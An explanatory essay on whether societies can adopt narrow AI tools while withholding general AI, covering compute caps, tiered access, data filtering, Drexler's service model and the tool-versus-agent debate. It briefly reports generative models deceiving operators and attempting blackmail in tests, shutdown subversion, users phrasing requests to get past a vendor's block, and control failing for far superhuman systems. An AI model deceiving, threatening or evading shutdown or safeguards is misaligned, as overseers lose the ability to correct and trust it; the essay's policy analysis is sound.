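# Whether a society can adopt narrow AI applications while withholding general AI capabilities

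## Applications, general capabilities and the places where they might be parted

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing Go, predicting the shape of a protein or flagging suspicious mammograms, no matter who operates it. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many unrelated tasks, including some that its makers did not anticipate. An application is a system put to one stated use in one setting. Some campaigners, researchers and legislators want to keep AI's good applications and withhold general capability, either altogether or above some level. Their critics doubt that the two can be separated.

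A hospital that wants help with mammograms could buy any of three products. The first is a scan reader, a network trained only on mammograms that returns the probability of cancer. The second is a radiology assistant, built by putting a general-purpose model behind an interface that accepts a scan, returns a finding and blocks every other request. The third is the same general-purpose model without the block, which radiologists could also ask about the staff rota, a tax return or a piece of code.

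The scan reader and the radiology assistant may look alike in daily use, since both take an image and flag a patient. But the scan reader can only produce a number, so no request will get an essay out of it. The radiology assistant is capable of writing one, and only the vendor's block prevents it. An employee of the vendor can lift that block, a user may find a phrasing that gets past it, and a thief who copies the model's files gets the whole model without the interface. This kind of product, a restricted interface, is the difficult case in most disputes about separating applications from general capabilities, because it is a narrow application of a general model.

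### How engineers make each kind

Both kinds of system are neural networks, which use long lists of adjustable numbers (weights) to turn an input into an output through many multiplications and additions. Training sets these weights. To train the scan reader, engineers collect mammograms whose outcome doctors already know, show the network one of them, and compare its answer with the known outcome. Suppose the network gives cancer a probability of 0.3 and the patient did have cancer. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, here −ln 0.3, or about 1.2; at 0.9 the penalty would have been about 0.1. The training program calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the penalty, changes them all slightly, and moves on to the next scan, repeating this millions of times. The resulting system is good at reading mammograms, but to read knee scans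 it would need new examples and new training, which amounts to building another system.

A general-purpose model starts from the same arithmetic but trains on a far broader task. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network a large share of all the good text ever written, often with images and sound, and the network has to predict each next fragment of text from what came before. The penalty is again the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct fragment. Continuing a chemistry textbook takes some knowledge of chemistry and continuing a radiologist's letter takes some knowledge of radiology, so this one task produces abilities that nobody listed in advance. The developer then fine-tunes this base model, training it further on smaller sets of examples, such as conversations for a chatbot or scans with their reports for a radiology product. Fine-tuning changes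 what a model does readily but does not normally erase its other abilities, which is why the radiology assistant could still write code once the block was removed.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, puts the leading models of early 2025 at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He estimates that everyone on Earth would need around a billion years to do as many calculations, at one every five seconds without a break. As a rule of thumb for language models, multiplying the number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six, gives the order of magnitude. A model with a hundred billion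 weights trained on ten trillion fragments would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training the scan reader would take far less computation than training a leading general model. An image network of ordinary size might use a few times 10¹⁰ operations on each image in training, so a million images, shown a hundred times each, would take a few times 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is millions of times less than a leading general model takes. Higher-resolution images would raise the figure, but not by enough to close the gap. Aguirre observes in Keep the Future Human that some of the most capable systems for speech, images, games and scientific prediction are much narrower than chatbots and fall well within his proposed limits on computation. He adds that many designs fall between the wholly narrow and the fully general.

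A FLOP count, however, measures the computation used to train a system, not the breadth of its capabilities. A firm could use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a program that only plays Go. The count also depends on which stages of development it includes. Aguirre's definition of training compute covers data preparation, training and fine-tuning, so the radiology assistant's total includes all the compute used for its underlying model, even if the vendor only fine-tuned it for an afternoon.

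### Four places to part them

The most thorough approach is to build only narrow systems. The hospital gets its scan reader, and the other two products do not exist. Developers, by choice or under compulsion, withhold general capability from everyone, including themselves, so there are no access restrictions that could fail. A government that wanted this would have to regulate training itself, before there was a product to judge. A House of Commons committee already wants a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. But one country's restraint leaves other countries free to train general systems, and even a ban limited to the most capable systems has this problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's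 summary of their American bill, pairs a domestic ban on superintelligence (roughly, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though the bill has its own definition) with export controls and a search for international agreements.

A developer can instead build a general model that lacks particular abilities. It can leave material on a subject out of the training data (data filtering) or alter the trained model to remove what it learned about that subject (unlearning). To the extent that either method works, no one, including the developer, can get that knowledge from the model, but its other abilities remain. The hospital's radiology assistant might then run on a model that retains knowledge of anatomy but cannot help anyone culture a dangerous virus.

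Legislators Sanders and Casar would have a federal agency supervise the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. In Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would require ministers to make rules on filtering out training data that contributes to certain dangerous skills, including cyberattack and manipulating people. The rules would also have to cover abilities that are harmless in themselves but could improve the dangerous ones, because training on one task can improve performance on another (transfer). A general model would still be general after these removals, and a developer would have to remove nearly all its capabilities to turn it into the scan reader.

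A developer can ration access to a general model without removing any of its capabilities. It can give the full capability to some customers and withhold it from others, or offer closely related models with different abilities unlocked for different users (tiered access). The radiology assistant is an example, because the vendor has the general model and the hospital can use only a small part of it. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes a larger case from April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic made its model Claude Mythos available only to selected technology companies after claims that it had discovered thousands of security vulnerabilities. Rationing stops working once a developer publishes the weights (an open-weight model), or a thief does, because anyone with the hardware can then run the model. The Commons committee heard that nobody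 can reliably recall some models after they have been widely copied.

The last possibility is to let people have the capability and forbid certain uses of it. A state might allow the hospital to license the unrestricted model but make it an offence to let the model discharge a patient without a doctor's decision. This withholds permission but leaves the hospital with the capability, so the state relies on inspection, penalties and most people's reluctance to break the law. The committee's proposal to criminalise the misuse of AI for harm is of this sort. Law can also enforce the other options, by prohibiting a training run, ordering a developer to filter its data or licensing its customers. A rule on use differs because it governs what people do with a system they already have.

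"Withholding general AI" can describe very different societies. If developers build only narrow systems, nobody has general AI. Under rationing, a country could claim to have withheld it while a few firms and ministries used it every day, and an argument about safety quickly becomes one about power. Some of these arrangements are also harder to undo than others. Where no general model exists, someone who wants one must pay for a training run of perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model lacks an ability because material was left out of its training, some fine-tuning on that material might be enough to restore it. A vendor can unlock a restricted interface by changing its settings, and a person can put a general model to a forbidden use by ignoring the law.

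### Generality, autonomy and danger

The term "general AI" often combines several properties that a policy may need to treat separately. Even "generality" can mean either doing a wide range of tasks or being able to specialise in any given one, as Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. (They deny that humans are general in either sense, since even the best human chess player is poor at chess by the standard of a computer.) The interface of a hospital's radiology assistant limits the range of tasks it does, but the underlying model remains adaptable, because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune it for another job. A law against products that do many things might therefore allow the assistant, while a law against models that can readily learn to do many things would not.

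Autonomy is the capacity to act over long periods without direction. ControlAI's bill has a usable test for something close to this. It says a system exercises a skill "independently" if the human part is "nominal or perfunctory", or if people merely supply resources or carry out steps at the system's direction. A system can be autonomous without being general. Aguirre's examples in Keep the Future Human include an auction-bidding bot, which acts alone but does only one thing; a small language model, which can discuss anything, though not very well, and takes no action of its own; and AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players and is easy to control. He is alarmed only by systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He uses the term Tool AI for AI that stays under human direction because it lacks that combination.

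Much of a system's autonomy comes from what engineers build around the model. They give it tools for searching the web or running programs, and they write software, called scaffolding, that feeds the output of one run into the next. The same weights might run only when given a mammogram in one system and work unattended for hours in another, so a regulator who inspected only the weights could miss the difference.

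A narrow system can be very dangerous, depending on its task and where it is used. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool that only predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use to a physician who has not yet noticed the infection. A narrow system can also be dangerous when it works, since a program that only proposes new molecules can propose poisons. A ban based only on generality would allow both of these systems and prohibit small language models, which are general but harm hardly anyone.

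### The question in late 2026

Legislators have begun to promise that narrow AI can be separated from general AI, though no one has yet shown how to do it. Casar told reporters in September that the American bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke of "medical breakthroughs" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). ControlAI's campaign statement likewise credits specialised AIs with advancing science and medicine (quoted in California Insider, *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*). Neither bill looks likely to pass. The American one faces long odds in a Republican Congress (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026), and the British one is a private member's bill, which very rarely becomes law (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). But pressure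 also comes from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must be able to control AI and that the technology must stay out of the hands of "bad actors" (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Developers already decide which customers get which abilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

There are four competing positions on what to do. Aguirre and others who share his view argue that narrow, controllable tools can supply almost everything people want from AI, so a society loses little by refusing the rest. Their most direct opponents reply that the most useful tools draw on general capability and would be worse, or would not exist, without it. Some writers on technology and society raise a different doubt, arguing that no tool comes without the industry, institutions and habits that produce and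 sustain it. Others, including several of the leading developers, would build general models and control who may use them and for what. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether specialised systems perform as well as general ones, whether a developer can keep a single capability out of a general model, whether legislators can distinguish the two kinds of system in a statute, and whether any society has ever adopted one use of a technology and refused the others.

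## The case for narrow tools without general AI

People who want AI's applications without its most general forms propose different limits. Anthony Aguirre would keep today's chatbots and go little further. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, would have liked society to have narrow systems first and general ones a decade or two later. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, would build a very general system that takes no actions. Aguirre has the most complete plan, and the others are easiest to understand by comparison with it.

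### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at about the human level. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) objects that people's abilities vary too much for there to be such a level. He uses the initials to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive work), three properties whose combination alarms him. His term "full AGI" means AI that has all three at or above the level of the best human experts.

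A system that lacks any one of the three properties still needs people. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist, but somebody has to give it a protein's sequence and then decide what to use the shape for. A system with all three properties could do the biologist's whole job, so an employer could replace the biologist with it. It could also pursue a goal through many steps that nobody had approved.

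Aguirre then argues that nobody could control a system far above the human level. If everyone in a company except the chief executive worked at a hundred times her speed, they would finish a year's work in less than four of her days, and she could only hear about most decisions afterwards. A superintelligent system would also do things that she could not follow at any speed. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. He cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory that says roughly that a controller needs as many settings as the thing it controls has ways of varying.

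Aguirre admits in a note that the formal results behind this are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. Ashby's law also doesn't prove enough for his argument, because a driver can stop an engine without matching everything the engine can do. Control depends on whether a very capable autonomous system would leave its off switch alone, which Ashby's law does not address. Someone confident that it would has little reason to accept the drawbacks of Aguirre's plan.

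Aguirre uses "Tool AI" for everything short of the triple combination, but the phrase is older than his essay. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, used it in 2012 for software that works out an answer and leaves the user to act on it. Aguirre's definition is broader and includes general-purpose models of about average human ability, as long as people have guaranteed control over them. Under his proposal, a hospital could therefore buy such a model as well as the scan reader, but he opposes the later, stronger models that could run the hospital.

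### Caps, liability and licences

Aguirre proposes hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any model's output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed at which a system runs. Developers would have to report totals above 10²⁵ FLOP or speeds above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. When he published the essay in March 2025, no existing model had reached the 10²⁷ FLOP limit.

The speed cap would restrict some models much more than others. By his estimate, a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to write at the pace of human thought, and the cap allows at least ten thousand times that. Models that reason at length before they answer use much more. OpenAI's o3 probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI, and a competent person takes perhaps 10 to 100 seconds to solve one. Matching that person's speed would take about 10²⁰ FLOP per second at either end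 of the range. A system as inefficient as o3, running at the cap, would therefore solve hard puzzles about as fast as a person, and it could not think a hundred times faster until engineers had reduced the computation its reasoning needs.

He chose computation because a regulator can count it. Software crosses borders easily, while advanced AI chips are scarce and come from very few suppliers. ASML makes the lithography machines used to produce them, and TSMC makes most of the chips. Manufacturers could also build locks into the hardware so that a large cluster would run only with regular permission from a regulator.

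The limits would not stay effective for long. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for the most capable models, then after five years a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 10²⁷, and he accepts that a cap would then not be useful for very long. An international agency could lower the cap, but each reduction would bring more ordinary hardware under supervision, which would weaken the plan's advantage of affecting only a few large companies.

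Aguirre relies on liability rather than the caps to discourage developers from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. The caps are a backstop against superintelligence, and he concedes that a limit on computation is unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI unless the limit is quite low. A developer whose system combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, whether or not anyone could prove fault, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. The developer could avoid these rules by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used less than a tenth of the computation the caps allow. Aguirre hopes companies would then choose to build safer systems. A five-tier licensing system would follow.

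| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed bound on the risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
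| 4 | Above either cap on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The tiers do not match the division between narrow and general systems. In Aguirre's examples, AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence and GPT-4 only in generality, so both are in tier 1. He also thinks an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. And he warns that the three properties are hard to separate in practice, because pushing one very far tends to raise the others. An extremely capable general system may be easy to make autonomous, in which case a developer who registered a tier 2 system would already have most of a tier 3 system.

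ControlAI prefers an outright ban. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, was the lead author of *A Narrow Path* (2024), which would send all work on the most advanced AI through a single international body. Aguirre also endorses that plan but expects it to need even more political will than his own. ControlAI says that a ban on superintelligence would leave specialised AI free to grow, and the computing figures support this for systems like AlphaFold. AlphaFold took roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, so a successor could use five million times as much before reaching Aguirre's cap. The claim is weaker for specialised products that run on a general-purpose model. The radiology assistant would keep its present model under a ban, but its vendor might never get a much better one.

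### What the tools would deliver

In the "Engineering the future" chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little by building narrow tools instead of AGI. The world already has nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists, he says, and it needs better instruments for them rather than an AI that is itself a scientist. He grants that cures would come later and calls this a real drawback. But he thinks rushing is the greater risk, because a society that rushes may lose everything, while one that waits can still build AGI once it is safe, and almost everyone will then enjoy the benefits.

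This claim relies heavily on "almost everyone." People who die of cancer during the wait get nothing from a cure that arrives after it, and if the wait lasted decades, there would be hundreds of millions of them. Aguirre could correctly reply that a catastrophe would kill them and everyone else, but then the argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is. He also says that overwhelming majorities of the public want slower, more careful development and no smarter-than-human AI, but that is little evidence of how many years they would wait for a treatment.

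Hassabis has given the position its best-known endorsement, although he also wanted AGI to be built eventually. He told The Guardian in 2025, in a passage reproduced in Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025), that given the choice he would have "left it in the lab for longer and done more things like AlphaFold", and perhaps cured cancer. The following year, in *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*, he told the journalist Cleo Abram that he would have preferred the best scientists to build AGI together, slowly, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if that took a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, companies would have built many narrow systems, and people would have had the resulting medicines and materials without waiting for AGI.

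Hassabis was describing an order of events in which AGI still came at the end. Some of his narrow systems would have borrowed algorithms from the AGI project, so the two kinds of research were connected even in his ideal world. He also sees benefits in what happened instead: the public has had time to get used to AI, and millions of users find faults that a laboratory would miss. In August 2026 he became Alphabet's chief scientist, working full-time on AGI, as Enikos' *Google* (2026) reports, and he now expects it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. His remark is good evidence that an expert thought narrow tools could have come first, but much weaker evidence that anyone could put things back in that order.

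His account of AlphaFold also suggests some caution about how much narrow tools can deliver by themselves. He told Abram that more than three million scientists use it. But finding a protein's structure is only a small part of discovering a drug, and he said that none of the medicines AlphaFold has helped with had gone further than clinical trials.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of chatbots, thinks the industry has chosen the wrong product. In a New York Times essay excerpted in Stephen Goforth's *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* (2025), he argues on safety grounds that generative systems have deceived their operators in tests and tried blackmail, while AlphaFold and Waymo's driving systems will not because they operate within much narrower limits. This is plainly right for AlphaFold, which only outputs the positions of atoms. Waymo is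 a weaker example. Its driving system will not threaten anyone either, but it acts by itself on public streets, where it has to handle unexpected situations and can kill people. Limiting a system's range of outputs rules out some kinds of misbehaviour but does not make its ordinary mistakes less harmful.

### Does mathematics favour the specialist?

Aguirre and Marcus argue mainly from safety. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argue that specialised systems will also perform better. Any developer has finite energy and computation. As a system divides these among more tasks, the share for each falls towards zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do them better. The group's example is an AI that folds both proteins and laundry, which they say is unlikely to beat a specialist at either task.

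Supporters of narrow tools cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. To illustrate a version for prediction, suppose that only four mammograms could ever exist and that a program has learned the right answers for three. If the fourth patient's having cancer and not having it count equally, any answer is right in one case and wrong in the other, so every method, including a coin toss, averages one half. With *n* unseen scans there are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers, and every method averages *n*/2 correct across all of them. Wolpert and Macready proved the equivalent for search. Any two methods that never test the same point twice do equally well after the same number of tests, averaged over every possible function from one finite set to another.

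The no-free-lunch theorem says that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. In nearly all of those problems, cancer has no connection with anything visible on a scan, because there are vastly more ways for answers to be random than to follow a pattern. Real tumours do have visible features. Once some problems are likelier than others, the methods need not perform equally, and one can beat another on all the problems that anyone is likely to meet. Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson argued in 2023 that this is true in practice, because many kinds of real data lean towards simple patterns and so do neural networks, even before training.

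The theorem shows that a method succeeds by suiting the problems it is used on. It does not favour specialists, since a specialist averages no better than a generalist over all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues are right to use it against definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. But a company selling a general-purpose model needs it to be good only at writing, coding, reading images and a few thousand other things that people do, and the theorem does not rule out a single system that suits all of them.

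The argument from finite resources is better, but it assumes that a developer must spend computation on each task separately. Suppose that learning to read mammograms takes nine units of computation to learn about images in general and one to learn about tumours, and that 99 other image tasks split the same way. Training a hundred specialists from scratch would take 1,000 units, while a single system that learned the common part once would need 109. If the tasks had nothing in common, the saving would disappear, and if learning one task damaged performance on another (negative transfer), the general system would do worse than the specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a shared structure can help each other. How much real tasks share has to be measured, because it cannot be derived from a theorem.

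The developer of a general-purpose model can also afford far more computation than the maker of a protein predictor, because a general-purpose model has a huge market. By Aguirre's figures, OpenAI could have divided GPT-4's training computation equally among a hundred thousand unrelated tasks and still given each as much as AlphaFold had.

Even if specialised systems do outperform general ones, Goldfeder and colleagues do not propose withholding general capability. They want systems that can quickly learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks that people cannot do. A law against general capability would surely cover such a system. They also observe that some large models already send each query to a specialised part of the network, and that a general system might match the specialists this way. This supports specialisation as an engineering principle, but it gives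 legislators no reason to expect the specialists to be separate systems.

### Many services and something to direct them

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a design for AI as separate services in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He started from how people develop AI, with research teams building products for particular jobs. If AI takes over more of the steps in that research, progress can speed up without any system rewriting itself. The result would be a growing stock of services, each of which accepts a defined task, spends limited time and resources on it, delivers a result and stops. This would not require a single agent with lasting goals of its own. For example, a city that wanted a new hospital might use one service to produce several designs and others to estimate the costs and look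 for faults, then leave the choice to its officials.

Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, already works a little like this. Hassabis described the method to Abram. One system proposes a compound, and others predict how strongly it will bind to the target protein and whether it will also bind to any of the roughly 20,000 other proteins in the human body. The software then adjusts the compound and repeats the predictions, and chemists test only the final candidates in a laboratory.

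One objection is that enough narrow tools, with a system to direct them, add up to a general system. The directing system would have to interpret whatever a user asked for, break it into parts, pick a service for each part and detect when the results made no sense. Those are general abilities. If it could also pursue a goal for weeks, the network would be an autonomous general agent, even though an inspector examining any single service would find nothing alarming.

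As his subtitle, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, suggests, Drexler accepts that the whole collection would be general, and he even includes services that develop new services. But he denies that it has to behave as one agent. People can keep planning separate from action, have independent systems check each other's work, and give no component a goal that outlasts its task. Aguirre cites Drexler's model with approval and argues similarly that only the composite would be both highly general and highly capable, and that people could monitor the steps inside it.

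This reply addresses the fear of a single runaway agent, but it does not show that a society can have these services without general capability. That depends largely on whether the set of services is fixed. A hospital can usefully combine a scan reader, a rota planner and a program that checks prescriptions, but no combination of them will complete a tax return. Isomorphic's loop likewise only designs drugs, however long it runs. This limit disappears once the director can write or commission a new tool for any job that comes along, and a general-purpose model that writes and runs programs can do this for a great many jobs.

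Aguirre's accounting rules deal with part of the problem. He counts the compute used to train and run every network that contributed to an output, so a developer could not evade the cap by splitting one large model into a thousand pieces. But small specialized models add so little to the total that about five million systems the size of AlphaFold would fit under 10²⁷ FLOP. The count also stops wherever a person has made a significant change to what one system passes to the next. This gives developers a reason to keep people involved, but may also tempt them to hire people to make changes that only look significant.

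Commercial pressure is another difficulty. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act will outcompete those that only advise, because an agent can choose what to look at next and does not have to wait for a human to approve each step. A firm using Drexler's services could save time by removing one approval, then another. If Branwen is right, the services will stay separate only where a law requires it or a cautious customer insists on it.

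### Generality without agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that could be as general as anyone liked but would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities attached. Developers train chatbots to imitate what people write and to please users, and Bengio thinks both kinds of training can produce systems with aims of their own. The Scientist AI would instead try to explain why somebody wrote a sentence on a website, without assuming that the sentence was true.

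Unlike the scan reader, the Scientist AI could answer a hospital's questions about mammograms, tax and computer code, but it would not rearrange the rota by itself as an autonomous agent could. Bengio would use it to speed up research and to guard against harmful actions by other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high.

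The design mainly guards against systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, and does much less to stop people with bad goals. Someone who wanted to culture a virus could ask a very knowledgeable system how to do it, even if the system had no aims of its own, unless its operator controlled who could ask what. A programmer could also turn the system into an agent by writing a loop that queries it for the action that would best achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and repeats. Aguirre suggests training such "oracle" systems to avoid questions about what to do, but many of the most useful questions are of that kind, such as whether a patient should have an operation.

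## The case that the most useful tools need general capability

Proponents of narrow tools assume that people would get most of AI's benefits from systems that do one job or leave all actions to people. Opponents argue that useful work consists of many different tasks, that general methods have repeatedly beaten hand-built ones, that systems that act can learn things that systems that only advise cannot, and that nobody knows how to build a general machine that can run every program except one. These arguments have separate premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

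### A fast tool in a slow process

In January 2026, Matthew Barnett defended faster AI development in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Guy Raveh commented that society could speed up the useful part and slow down the rest. It seemed to him that most scientific advances from AI so far had come from AI systems for biology like AlphaFold, which are distinct from the language models that cause most of the worry.

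Barnett disagreed. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many jobs, because somebody has to develop, manufacture, distribute and deliver a medical discovery before it helps a patient. He says more money for medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction, that medical research alone would not have created.

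Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much time a tool can save by speeding up only one step of a process. If a step takes a fraction *p* of the total time and a tool makes that step *s* times faster, the whole process takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its former time. However large *s* becomes, the process still takes at least 1 − *p* of its former time. Suppose, in round numbers, that a drug takes ten years to develop: one to find a compound, seven for clinical trials and two for everything else, including manufacture and regulatory filings. A tool that found the compound instantly would save one year, while a general assistant that cut the time for every step by 15% would save a year and a half.

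The same law also limits the general assistant, which can remove a bottleneck only if the bottleneck is work it can do. Much of a trial is spent waiting to see what happens to the patients, such as whether a tumour returns, and better reasoning does not shorten that wait. If four of the seven trial years were spent waiting, the trial would still take four years even if an AI did all the other work instantly.

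Developers can also aim a narrow tool at the slow step. Abhishaike Mahajan, in *AI After Drug Development*, agrees that drug companies rarely lack ideas for new drugs and that testing each idea is expensive. He works for Noetik, a startup whose models study the tissue in and around a tumour to predict which patients will respond to a drug. He puts the failure rate of cancer drugs at 95% and would count a fall to 70% as success. That fall would cut the number of drugs a company tests for each one that works from twenty to three or four, a factor of six. Mahajan, who has a professional interest in this clinical work, says it is not obvious that any of it has produced results yet.

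The bottleneck argument is stronger for tasks that nobody has built a tool for. A drug company has to answer regulators' queries, rewrite trial protocols and chase suppliers, and many of these jobs are too small or too rare to justify their own tools. If specialised tools made 60% of the work instant, the other 40% would still limit the company to two and a half times its old speed. A general-purpose model could do some of the rest, but today's models may already be good enough for letters and forms, and Aguirre's plan would keep them. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to building only narrow systems than to capping the capability of general ones.

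Barnett also claims that general agents are risky for the same reason they are useful, so nobody can remove the danger without making them less useful. This is plausible, since running a purchasing department gives an agent the means to ruin it. But the loss of usefulness may be small compared with the gain in safety. If the agent needs a signature for any order above £10,000, the firm waits a few minutes for its largest orders and avoids most of the ways the agent could bankrupt it.

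### General methods and general systems

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the biggest lesson of seventy years of AI research is that general methods that exploit ever-cheaper computation work best. In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first and then stops helping, and eventually somebody overtakes them by applying search or learning on a much larger scale.

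The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive amounts of search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with hand-coded knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and systems that learned from large training sets later improved on those statistical methods. Computer vision researchers likewise discarded their early methods, which looked for edges and simple shapes.

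Sutton's argument is compatible with narrow AI. The winners in chess and Go were narrow systems, and the program that beat Kasparov could not play Go or recognise speech. The engineers of the hospital's scan reader also followed Sutton's advice, because they did not tell it what a tumour looks like. His examples support general *methods*, which engineers can apply afresh to each of many problems, but they leave open whether one *system* should handle all the problems.

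Sutton's lesson favors general systems over specialized ones that also learn from data only if the boundaries between tasks are a kind of human knowledge that designers should not build in. An engineer who trains the scan reader only on mammograms has decided in advance that training on other images and the medical literature would not improve it. Someone who took Sutton's lesson further might expect a system that trained on everything, and learned for itself what was relevant, to outperform the scan reader eventually. Sutton's wish for agents that "can discover like we can" is consistent with this view, but he gives no example of a general system outperforming a specialized system that also learned from data.

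The premise that the most useful tools need general capability is most convincing where data are scarce. A Go program can generate as much training data as its computing power allows by playing against itself. A program that reads mammograms can't produce new cases this way, so once it has learned what it can from every mammogram with a known outcome, more computation will help little. Training on broader data gives it more to learn from, provided the other tasks have enough in common with its own.

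Sutton's lesson is also a weaker objection to a cap on computation than it might seem, because a successor to AlphaFold could use much more computation than AlphaFold did and still stay under Aguirre's limit.

### From advising to acting

The debate about tools and agents goes back to Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute was a charity that wanted to work out safe goals for a superhuman AI, and Karnofsky thought it had neglected the easier option of building AI as a tool, like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. On his definition, a tool and an agent both start by calculating the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given data D. The tool then explains A to the user, while the agent carries it out. He expected programmers to be able to separate the two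 steps even in an AI far more intelligent than people. His proposal therefore restricts agency and allows any amount of generality.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that most software already acts without human approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture instead of suggesting a change to the driver, and a factory robot places the next part itself instead of advising a worker where to put it. He also doubted that people could check a very capable tool's advice. If it proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they could not even verify that the protein would fold as claimed. AlphaFold has since made that check much easier, but its output is also a prediction, and folding correctly does not prove that a protein cures cancer.

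Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that commercial pressure favors agents over tools. It also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data and experiments can learn more from the same amount of effort.

Suppose a drug harms cells in a dish at every dose above some threshold between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and at none below it. A system that learns from randomly chosen doses needs roughly a thousand tests to locate the threshold to within about a milligram. A system that chooses its own doses can start at 500, go to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests narrow it to 1,000/2¹⁰, or just under one milligram. Finding such a threshold to within a fraction ε of the range takes on the order of 1/ε random tests but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. Real experiments are noisy and have more than one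 variable, so the reduction is usually much smaller. For one family of statistical designs, Branwen cites possible gains of 50% or more over spreading the measurements evenly.

An agent can also get data that no archive contains. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and exploring positions that never occurred in those games. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain little about how to recover from them. A tool that learned only from such records may fail badly when something unusual happens.

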